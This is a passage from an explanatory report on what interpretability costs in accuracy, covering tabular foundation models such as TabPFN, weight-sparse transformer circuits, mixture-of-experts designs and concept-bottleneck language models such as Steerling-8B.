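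Overall accuracy hides this difference because it counts every house, including the many cheap ones that almost any model gets right. The same problem affects an older, often repeated finding by the statistician David Hand. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites his result that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. The housing data fit this finding if predictive power means improvement over a trivial guess. Always guessing "below $645,000" is right 75% of the time. XGBoost improves on that by 14 percentage points and logistic regression by 13, or 93% as much, but an assessor would still notice the difference in wasted visits.

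The student data may understate the gap. Two features, absences and past failures, included information from the year the models were predicting. Bell and colleagues considered this harmless because it helped all the models, but an easier task can leave less room for a complex model to do better. On the housing data, early models relied most on zip codes, which Bell and colleagues removed because they are strongly correlated with race and because few participants in the planned experiment would know the areas.

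In that experiment, 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing each used one readable and one opaque system. The readable systems came with their tree diagram or formula, and half the opaque systems came with SHAP explanations. Participants had to predict a system's output for a given student or house, then name the feature that most influenced the system's outputs overall.

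Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable and opaque systems in either task. Participants rated the readable systems as more confusing. People who saw a decision tree often named the feature at its root as the most important, whether or not it was. The researchers suggest that the extra detail overwhelmed some users.

This is a real problem for the assumption that a readable model will be understood, but it is weaker evidence that opaque models are just as understandable. Participants spent only about nine or ten minutes on the survey, and all of them, including those with an opaque system and no SHAP explanation, saw a ranking of the features by importance. The opaque model was a random forest with the same precision on the housing data as the decision tree (0.78). No participant tried to understand the XGBoost model that had the seven-point advantage. Being able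 to guess a model's output also does not mean being able to find its errors, which was Rudin's main reason for wanting to read the model.

### How a pre-trained model reads a table

These comparisons set readable models against opaque ones that researchers had trained separately for each data set. Pre-trained tabular models, also called tabular foundation models, are instead trained in advance. To build the best known, TabPFN, its developers generated a vast number of artificial tables from random causal rules, in which some columns help determine others, and trained a network to predict the tables' missing outcomes.

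A lender with 800 past loans gives TabPFN all 800 rows with their outcomes, together with a new applicant's row, and the network predicts the applicant's outcome without further training. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), who built a software library for such models, explain that the "fit" step only supplies these rows and changes none of the network's parameters.

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) describes the second version, TabPFN v2, which turns every cell of the table into a vector. Its layers then alternate between letting each cell draw on other rows in the same column and letting it draw on other columns in the same row. After the last layer, the network converts the vector for the blank outcome into a probability for each possible answer.

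In theory, this procedure approximates Bayesian inference:

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, φ) × P(φ | D)

D is the table of past loans, x the new applicant, y her outcome and φ one of the processes that might have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all these processes and gives more weight to those that fit the table well. The network has learned to produce roughly this average directly, without listing the processes, so the lender has no single tree or equation to inspect. The prediction depends on millions of parameters and, potentially, on every past loan.

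Lotfian Delouee and colleagues cite a *Nature* paper in which TabPFN's developers found that version 2 outperformed all previous methods on data sets with up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN-3, released in 2026, accepts up to a million rows. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN v2 with two rivals that other groups built using different designs. On 49 classification data sets, TabPFN v2 had an average accuracy of 0.854, Mitra 0.860 and TabICLv2 0.864.

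Researchers now often compare tabular models on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 hand-selected data sets that uses repeated splits of each data set and extensive model tuning. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) used TabArena results to look for a rule for when a pre-trained model is the better choice. They chose the best model in each family on validation data before scoring it on test data, which avoids the lucky-score problem in the INSEAD and Antwerp study.

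They tested hundreds of properties of the data sets. Only one was reliably associated with the performance gap between pre-trained models and the rest, and it did not help predict which family would perform best on a held-out data set. This casts some doubt on the INSEAD and Antwerp researchers' attempt to explain the gaps in their own results. They found that opaque models gained more on data that a straight line separates poorly, and less on noisy data. The effect of noise agrees with Semenova and colleagues' theory, but the INSEAD and Antwerp researchers selected these properties from a long list and did not test them on new data sets. A hospital would do better to try both kinds of model on its own records than to choose between them based on such properties.

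### Hospital records and the 3,000-row limit

Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, report scores for boosted trees and eight pre-trained models on eight clinical data sets. Performance is ROC-AUC, averaged over three random splits of the data. Their results for XGBoost and TabPFN-3 on five of these data sets are:

| Data set | Rows | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
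|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 270 | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Breast Cancer | 699 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| MIMIC-III | 26,538 | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| eICU | 30,000 | 0.792 | 0.759 |

TabPFN-3 led on the three small data sets and XGBoost on the two large ones, which contain intensive-care records. On the other three clinical data sets, the two models' scores were within 0.002 of each other.

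The small data sets provide weak evidence. A fifth of the Heart data is 54 patients, and XGBoost's score there had a standard deviation of 0.041 across the splits, more than twice the gap between its score and TabPFN-3's. On the intensive-care data, XGBoost's lead was several times larger than the variation in its score.

But Cannistraci and Vogt gave TabPFN-3 at most 3,000 rows as context, while XGBoost could learn from all the training data, roughly 18,000 rows for MIMIC-III and 20,000 for eICU. They also switched off the usual averaging over several runs of the model. These choices suited their aim of comparing each pre-trained model with a compressed version of itself. On the larger data sets, their scores for the pre-trained models were 0.007 to 0.029 lower than those on TabArena's public leaderboard, depending on the model. TabPFN-3 trailed XGBoost by not much more than that on the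 hospital data, 0.027 and 0.033. XGBoost's lead may therefore be largely due to the row limit, and a fair test would give both models the same patients.

### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

A hospital that wants to know what a readable model would cost it in accuracy could split the answer into two parts:

(pre-trained − readable) = (pre-trained − tree ensemble) + (tree ensemble − readable)

Breiman and Rudin's disagreement concerns only the performance gap between tree ensembles and readable models. On tabular data this gap is usually small, though Bell and colleagues' housing data show that it can depend on the measure used. Pre-trained models and tree ensembles are both opaque, so a hospital that replaces XGBoost with TabPFN does not give up a readable model.

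The gap between pre-trained models and tree ensembles matters even to a hospital that uses an additive model. Each time the best opaque model improves, the hospital gives up more accuracy by keeping its interpretable one.

Cannistraci and Vogt's results suggest the current size of this gap. On their 38 classification data sets from TabArena, XGBoost averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.860, TabPFN-3 0.861 and TabFM, a much larger pre-trained model, 0.867. On 25 other data sets, some with hundreds of thousands of rows, XGBoost averaged 0.856, TabPFN-3 0.841 and TabFM 0.875. TabFM led XGBoost by about one or two hundredths even with the row limit, and might lead by more without it.

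Adding these figures to the gaps that Bell and colleagues or the INSEAD and Antwerp researchers measured would be a mistake, because the equation holds only when all three models are tested on the same data with the same measure. Averages may also mislead, since a hospital's own data set could be one of the few with a large gap.

### Looking inside TabPFN

The choice between TabPFN and an additive model would be less stark if people could follow how TabPFN reaches its outputs. Biloš and colleagues found that TabPFN v2 behaves much like a weighted vote. At one late layer, it gives most of the weight to a handful of past rows, whose outcomes largely determine the prediction for the new row. When they forced that layer to weight every row equally, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class.

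A lender using TabPFN could in principle show an applicant the past borrowers whose outcomes most influenced the prediction. This resembles the nearest-neighbour method, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* lists among the interpretable models and which predicts from the most similar past cases. But the user of that method chooses the formula for similarity, whereas TabPFN has learned its own, so showing the applicant those borrowers would not explain why they counted as similar.

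The vote is also only an approximation. By itself it had an accuracy of 0.804, five percentage points below the full model, so the two must disagree on at least 5% of cases. Biloš and colleagues present it as a simple description of the model's behaviour, not of its internal computation. It also does not describe every competing model. TabICLv2 behaves as if it compared the new row with the average row of each class, and applying TabPFN's vote to it cut accuracy by about 40 points.

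Gupta and colleagues tested whether TabPFN v2 calculates in intermediate steps. They gave it artificial tables in which the outcome was a × b + c and trained a simple linear formula to recover a × b from the network's internal activity. The product was easy to recover in the middle layers but harder in later ones, as the final answer formed. This suggests that the network calculates the outcome in stages, although recovering a number from a network does not prove that the network uses it. TabPFN also encoded the same kind of quantity differently from one table to the next. A lender that had worked out how the model encodes a quantity for one set of loans might therefore have to repeat the work for another.

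TabPFN may also be more complicated than it needs to be. Cannistraci and Vogt replaced 23 of TabPFN-3's 24 main blocks with a single linear map, and its score on MIMIC-III fell only from 0.792 to 0.783. The compressed model needs much less memory, but it still has millions of parameters and is no easier for a doctor to interpret.

A more promising route is distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. Cannistraci and Vogt describe a 2026 paper by Tanna and colleagues, on distilling pre-trained tabular models for health data, as training a separate student model for each task. A developer could make the student an explainable boosting machine, fitted to TabPFN's probabilities instead of the recorded outcomes. If the hospital used the student to make the predictions, its curves would be the actual computation, and it would no longer matter to the patient how closely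 the student matched TabPFN. The student still could not copy any pattern that involves three or more features. The INSEAD and Antwerp imitations suggest that such a student might be slightly more accurate than a readable model trained directly. However, they were small trees, rules and regressions copying older opaque models, so they give little idea of how much of TabPFN's accuracy an additive student would keep.

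## Language models trained with sparse weights

No known readable model predicts text nearly as well as a large network, so some researchers have restricted the network during training to make its computation easier to follow. The most direct measurement of how much this reduces performance comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights, the parameters that set how strongly one unit of a network affects another, are zero. They measured performance and interpretability on the same models. Performance in this section means prediction loss.

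### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary (dense) network, each neuron has a weight for every number in the vector it reads, so it may have thousands of incoming connections. This makes it easy for the network to spread one concept over many neurons and to give each neuron several meanings (superposition). Both are much harder when each neuron has only a few connections.

The OpenAI models resemble GPT-2, the company's language model from 2019. Most have eight layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. OpenAI trained them on Python code that its larger models had written, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. After each training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. It began with a dense network and kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.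 The program still updated the zeroed weights, so a weight could return if an update made it large enough.

The researchers also added one dense part, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. A person can read this table directly, and the few remaining weights don't have to store the same information.

### Circuit size as a measure of interpretability

A network with few connections can still be incomprehensible, so Gao and colleagues measured interpretability separately, by the size of the model's circuits. A circuit is the small part of a network that carries out one behaviour. Smaller circuits are easier to understand because a person can examine ten connections individually, but not ten thousand.

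They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it has to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, a pruning program then searched for the smallest group of nodes that could still do the job. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention operation, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of a token's vector. The program minimised

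task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

where k sets the penalty for each extra node. It froze every deleted node at its average activity, so that the node could no longer carry information about the particular input. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The researchers then counted the edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes, and averaged the counts over the tasks.

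Circuit size is an incomplete measure of interpretability, as the researchers acknowledge. A small circuit can contain nodes with no clear meaning, and a node's exact strength may matter as well as whether it is active. They tested the second point by forcing each node in a circuit to take one of two values. The results were noisy, but circuits generally tolerated this better in models with more nonzero weights. Greater sparsity therefore made circuits smaller but tended to make their nodes harder to describe as simply on or off.

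### The circuit that closes a string

In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One sparse model produces the matching closing mark with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges, small enough to draw in full.

Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses attention, the operation by which a language model moves information between tokens. Each earlier token has a key and a value, the current token has a query, and attention copies values mainly from the tokens whose keys match the query. In this circuit, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value.

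To illustrate with invented numbers, the two neurons might have the values 1 and 1 at an opening double quote, 1 and −1 at an opening single quote, and 0 and 0 at every other token. At the end of the string, the attention operation finds the token whose first value is 1 and copies its second value. A result near 1 makes a closing double quote more likely, and a result near −1 makes a closing single quote more likely.

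This describes the computation itself, unlike a SHAP report on a loan decision. The description is still slightly simplified, because the researchers treat the query as a constant. When they forced it to be constant on all the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the operation's output. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses 9. Only some of the nodes mean the same thing throughout the training text.

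A person can use such a description to predict a model's mistakes. For example, another circuit decides whether to end a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Both the pruned circuit and the complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

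The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks the type of a variable.

### Smaller circuits at a much higher price

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar prediction loss on ordinary code. The circuits were also necessary, since the model did badly on a task when the researchers froze only the nodes in that task's circuit.

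If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but a worse loss. This is the trade-off that Breiman and DARPA described. But a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and a better loss, much as Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition had suggested. The larger model has more possible positions for its connections, and each neuron has fewer connections.

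The main drawback of sparse models is therefore the computing power they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. If the dense model cost $1 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

Most of this is due to hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units built for such blocks and about 60 trillion in its other units. It generally cannot use the faster units when the nonzero weights are scattered. Better software would help, but the researchers think sparse models of this kind can never match dense ones in efficiency, even on specialised chips, because the wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space.

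Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while even the small language models in the loan test have billions of parameters. They conclude that the method will not produce frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, or fully explain existing ones. They would like to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns of computation that recur in larger systems. This might not work, since they acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply. OpenAI also says in its summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that large parts of the sparse models remain uninterpreted.

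### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could help explain a dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with a set of "bridges", each of which translates the dense model's internal activity at one layer into the sparse model's activity, and back again. They trained them so that a computation could start in one model, cross a bridge, finish in the other and still give the dense model's predictions.

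They tried this with a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found the channel that records the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. They then translated the change across the bridge and applied it to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

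These preliminary results suggest that the dense model holds information about quotation marks in a form that the bridge can find, but they do not establish that the dense model uses the same nine-edge circuit. Explaining the dense model this way would rely on a translation, which again might not be faithful.

### Whether the pruned circuits are the real ones

Fidelity may also be a problem within the sparse models. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and only some did on the third. But the pruning program showed signs of creating circuits as well as finding them.

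Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task in which the correct continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still produced a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences, so someone who studied one of those circuits would have wrongly expected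 the complete model to fail on them too.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of freezing them at their average, and thinks the original method may be more faithful, though that method gave circuits of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori's criticism applies to pruning, not to sparse training. It casts some doubt on the 16-fold figure, which depends on pruning, and Drori suggests checking whether the result holds with a better method. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because the circuit correctly predicted errors in the complete model.

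In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program to identify those places, for example by checking whether the token is a number between 200 and 209. To test the program, they restored the weight only in the places it identified, and then only in the rest of the text.

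Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss. If restoring it at the places the description identifies removes 80% of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else removes 10%, the description scores 0.8, the lower of 0.8 and 0.9 (1 − 0.1). The researchers required a score of at least 0.75 and ruled out descriptions that applied to more than half the text. They then repeated the test on ten new samples of text.

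About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had descriptions that passed reliably. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same design and training text. There, 9.6% of nonzero weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training seems to help even without pruning, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable description. Even a description that passes covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

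### Finding sparse circuits without sparse training

Other researchers have tried to avoid the cost of training a sparse model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with a finished dense model and replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

The product of A and B passes through intermediate units. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it can serve as a node in a circuit. The product only approximates W, and the fitting program makes the approximation most accurate for the kinds of activity that occur in the model.

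When the replacements were equally close to the original model, this method produced circuits with fewer connections than rival methods did, and it used less than 1% as much training data. The largest model tested was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, but the researchers replaced only one matrix in it. They replaced all 48 main matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2, where the errors added up and they had to train the new values further. The method needs far less computing power than sparse training, but people who use it are interpreting an approximation of the original model.

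Dense models may also be less tangled than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons of language models give as sparse a description of the computation as sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to untangle a model's activity. If so, some circuits may be traceable without special training or replacement.

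### Limiting activity instead of connections

Before OpenAI restricted the connections, researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, had tried to restrict how many neurons are active at once. Their softmax linear unit, from 2022, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a total that strongly favours large values:

output = u × softmax(u)

If three neurons have inputs of 4, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. The strongest neuron's input is 4 times as large as each of the others, but its output is about 80 times as large. This competition encourages neurons to specialise. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that more neurons each represented a single concept, without reducing language-modelling performance.

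The gain was partly illusory. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the weakly active neurons still carried several features each. A later step, layer normalisation, rescales the activity and can make those small values large again. The model could therefore keep using superposition in a less visible form, which may help explain why performance did not suffer.

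A stricter limit closes off that route. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories and, in most of them, set all but the most active neurons in each layer to exactly zero. Their loss followed a simple formula:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the width of the neuron layers relative to the model's vectors, and K is the number of neurons that may be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down.

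To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether the neuron was active in new examples. Random guessing would be right half the time. The guesses were right 87% of the time for a model with 8 active neurons per layer, and 61% for a dense model with the same loss. The sparse model's layers were eight times as wide, so its main drawback was again size. These results come from five-layer models trained only on simple stories.

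Developers already use a coarser kind of sparsity to save computing power. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a version in which few neurons are active within each expert. The paper reports performance comparable to dense models and a lower loss than GPT-2's, though GPT-2 was then six years old.

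Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, instead used a huge number of tiny experts, hoping each would learn one thing. An outside explainer, *Monet: Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers Explained*, gives the number as about 250,000 per layer and describes how developers can remove a single ability, such as writing Python, and leave the others largely unharmed. This is evidence that the experts specialise, but it does not show whether the design raises the loss. The survey of intrinsic interpretability by Gao, Meng and colleagues warns that with so many experts, training can easily leave some overused and others idle.

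Ordinary mixture-of-experts models may already be somewhat easier to interpret than dense ones. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well individual neurons identify particular concepts. Within experts, one neuron often did nearly as well as a large group, but in dense models one neuron usually did much worse. The effect was stronger in models that used fewer experts at once. This suggests that developers who chose the design to save money also gained some interpretability.

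The experts themselves are harder to label. *RouterInterp*, a study that included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, presents evidence that each expert handles a mixture of narrow, unrelated features rather than one broad subject. Both findings can be true because an expert may contain many neurons that each have a clear meaning but little in common. Someone who knows which experts a model used for a loan application would therefore still have to examine the neurons inside them to learn what the model was doing.

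## Language models that predict through named concepts

Sparse training makes the parts of a network easier to separate, but someone still has to work out what each part means. With a concept bottleneck, designers instead first list concepts that people understand, then train a network to detect them and to base its prediction on what it detects. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifying images, and others have since applied it to language models. In this section, performance means accuracy for models that classify text, and prediction loss or benchmark scores for models that generate it.

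### Predicting through a layer of concepts

One of Koh and colleagues' tasks was to grade the severity of knee disease from an X-ray. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, use it to illustrate the design, which has two steps:

X-ray → concepts → grade

The first step is a network that estimates what a doctor would look for, such as the space in the joint and bony growths on the thigh bone. The second step, often just a weighted sum, turns those values into a grade. The training program minimises

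task loss + λ × concept loss

where the task loss measures errors in the grade, the concept loss measures errors against concept labels that people supplied, and λ sets the balance between them. If the model overlooks a bony growth, a doctor can correct that one value and recalculate the grade.

A concept bottleneck can lose accuracy because its list of concepts may leave out useful information. Debot and Marra (2025) point out in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that even a complete list may not be enough. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts contain everything needed, but no weighted sum of them gives the right answer in all four cases.

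Many designers therefore add a side channel, which recovers accuracy by letting other information bypass the concepts. The final step may then be easy to read even when the prediction does not use the concepts, as with the residual in Barbiero and colleagues' theory.

Debot and Marra propose measuring how much a model depends on its side channel. A tester runs the model normally, then again with the side channel set to values that do not depend on the input, and counts how often the two predictions agree. If 600 of 1,000 loan decisions stay the same, the score is 0.60. Their inequality gives a margin of error of about four percentage points for a test of this size, although their own example gives two. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. Penalizing disagreement between the two runs reduced that reliance substantially.

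Their analysis also shows a conflict between making the final step readable and limiting the model's use of the side channel. A simple final step is easy to read but cannot combine concepts in complicated ways, so the model has to send more information through the side channel to reach the same accuracy. An opaque final step can get more out of the concepts.

### When a concept carries more than its name

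A model without a side channel can still get around the bottleneck through concept leakage, in which the value of a concept carries information that its name does not describe. For example, suppose a lending model reads applicants' letters and gives each applicant a value between 0 and 1 for "late payments". Two applicants have equally bad payment records, but only one has a steady income. If the task loss also shapes the concept values, the model might give the applicant with the steady income 0.81 and the other 0.84, and the final step might learn to treat the difference as a sign of income. A loan officer would read both values as "has paid late".

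Sinha and Zhang cite 2021 research that found significant leakage when a model learned its concepts and its task together, even when the concepts were uncorrelated. They also describe an experiment in which models still gave values for a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that contained it.

Leaked information tends to make a concept model more accurate. If the model is as accurate as an ordinary one, its list of concepts may be excellent, or its concepts may encode information that their names do not describe, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

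### Sorting texts by concept

This ambiguity affects the best-known concept bottleneck for text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid labelling concepts by hand or with a large language model. Labelling their biggest classification task, with 560,000 texts and 476 concepts, would have taken a large language model about 267 million queries. They asked ChatGPT once per class for a list of relevant concepts, then used a small model to score how similar each text was to each concept. This took about 1.6 hours on their largest data sets. They then trained a language model to reproduce the scores, and used a weighted sum of its predicted scores, with most weights at or near zero, to choose the class.

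These scores contained errors, so the researchers adjusted them before training. If a text's true class was sport, for example, they set its scores for concepts proposed for other classes to zero. The table compares the resulting models, called CB-LLMs, with an ordinary version of RoBERTa (a small language model from 2019) that the researchers trained on the same task.

| Task | Ordinary model | CB-LLM without correction | CB-LLM with correction |
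|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics (AG News) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The concept bottleneck lowered accuracy by one to five percentage points without the correction. The correction almost eliminated this gap, and on two tasks the concept model scored slightly higher than the model without a bottleneck. The concept model receives the true class only during training, so this information does not inflate its test accuracy.

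The meaning of the concepts is less certain after the correction. An article about a football club's debts, labelled as sport, would teach the model that no business concept is present. Each concept value then reflects both how well the text fits the concept and which class the text belongs to. Sun and colleagues regard the correction as repairing bad labels, and for many texts it probably does. But it also builds the class label into the concept values, and the average gain of 3.5 points in accuracy may come from either effect.

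They also asked people to judge the explanations, and report an average rating 1.5 times that of earlier designs. In one task, people rated how well a concept's name fit the texts that activated it most. A concept that also encoded the class could easily pass this test, since its strongest examples would still seem to match its name.

Sorting news into four topics needs only a few hundred concepts, but no such list covers everything a chatbot might write. Sun and colleagues' version for generating text therefore adds an unlabelled channel alongside the concepts. According to Gao and colleagues' survey of intrinsic interpretability, a form of adversarial training removes information about the named concepts from that channel. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept layers at several depths of the network instead of one near the output. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein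 design* (2024) adapts a method from image generators to a model that generates protein sequences.

Two other designs make a model's computation easier to read without naming concepts in advance. Hewitt and colleagues' Backpack model (2023) gives each word in its vocabulary several fixed vectors, which tend to correspond to different senses of the word. It predicts from a weighted sum of these vectors, so a reader can see how much each sense contributed, although an ordinary network still computes the weights. Tamkin and colleagues' codebook features (2024) replace a layer's activity with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list. People must work out what each vector means. Gao and colleagues also note that the tests used relatively small models.

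### How Steerling-8B divides a score

The largest attempt to build named concepts into a language model is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained it with concept labels from the start.

Training Steerling-8B first required a list of concepts for text of every kind. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped these by meaning, discarded incoherent groups, had a model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, ranging from whole fields of science to single techniques for training neural networks. A smaller model then used the list to label the training text, about 11 billion passages. By a rough count, the labelling took two or three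 per cent as much computation as training Steerling-8B, far less than sparse weights add.

Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the names made sense to people. Annotators saw words typical of each of 34 concepts and rated possible names from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. In an earlier stage with 100 concepts, 17% of responses judged the typical words to be incoherent. So most of the names are probably reasonable descriptions of groups of text. The model's explanations need such names to make sense, but the ratings don't establish that the model uses each concept as named.

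Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in gradually, using the text before the block and whatever it has already filled in. At each blank, its last layer produces a vector, which a concept module divides into three parts:

vector = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each known concept has its own direction in vector space, and the model multiplies that direction by an activation between 0 and 1. The unknown part works the same way, but its 101,196 concepts are not labelled in advance; the model learns them during training. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position. The residual is the rest of the vector. Because the step from this vector to each possible token's score is linear, the score divides exactly into contributions from the known, unknown and residual parts.

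Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token "ballot" gets 2.1 from known concepts such as "state elections", 0.9 from unknown concepts and 0.3 from the residual, for a total score of 3.3. Guide Labs' main measure of how far predictions pass through concepts is

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

which here is 3.0 / 3.3, or 0.91. The named concepts supply only 2.1 / 3.3, or 0.64. Steerling-8B's average was 0.876 before instruction tuning, the final training that teaches it to answer requests. That leaves about 12% for the residual, but the figure is compatible with the named concepts supplying most of the rest or very little of it.

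The split is exact by definition, because the residual is whatever the concepts leave over. The parts would add up exactly even if the concept activations were random. For the same reason, editing a concept's activation affects the output only if the residual stays fixed. If someone recalculated the residual after the edit, it would cancel the change. Whether the split is informative therefore depends on training. Madsen and colleagues trained the known concepts to match the labels and the unknown ones to reproduce what the known ones missed. They also randomly dropped part of the residual so that the model would rely on it less.

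They also tried a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters and no residual, so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Performance fell sharply. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing scores 25%. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February release post, reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several tasks, but in that test the company removed it from a finished model. The results may differ because the residual matters more while the model is learning than afterwards. Both tests kept the unknown concepts, so neither measures how well a model would perform if it predicted from named concepts alone.

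### Whether the cost grows with scale

Interpretable designs that work in small models often become impractical in large ones, so the most important experiment in the paper is about scale. Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model, an ordinary one that predicts the next token and a diffusion model, each with and without the concept module. This gave four families, with sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the concept module. For each family they found the lowest loss at several levels of computing power and fitted

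lowest loss = a × Cᵇ

where C is the training computation and b is negative. They conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset and not a penalty that grows with scale. A web page of the same title, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes the loss curves as having "the same slope and a small constant gap".

The fitted slopes are steeper for the concept models. For the next-token models, b was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them, so ten times as much computation would lower the loss by about 13% and 15% respectively. For the diffusion models, b was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them, which corresponds to reductions of about 11% and 15%. The 90% confidence intervals do not overlap in either pair. Taken literally, the results imply that the gap shrinks as computation increases and that concept models eventually overtake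 opaque ones.

Madsen and colleagues give a good reason not to believe this. All the models used the same list of concepts, whatever their size. In the smallest, the concept module made up 89% of the parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. This put the small concept models at a special disadvantage, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. Shrinking the list along with the model would have given a fairer comparison but made the small models less interpretable.

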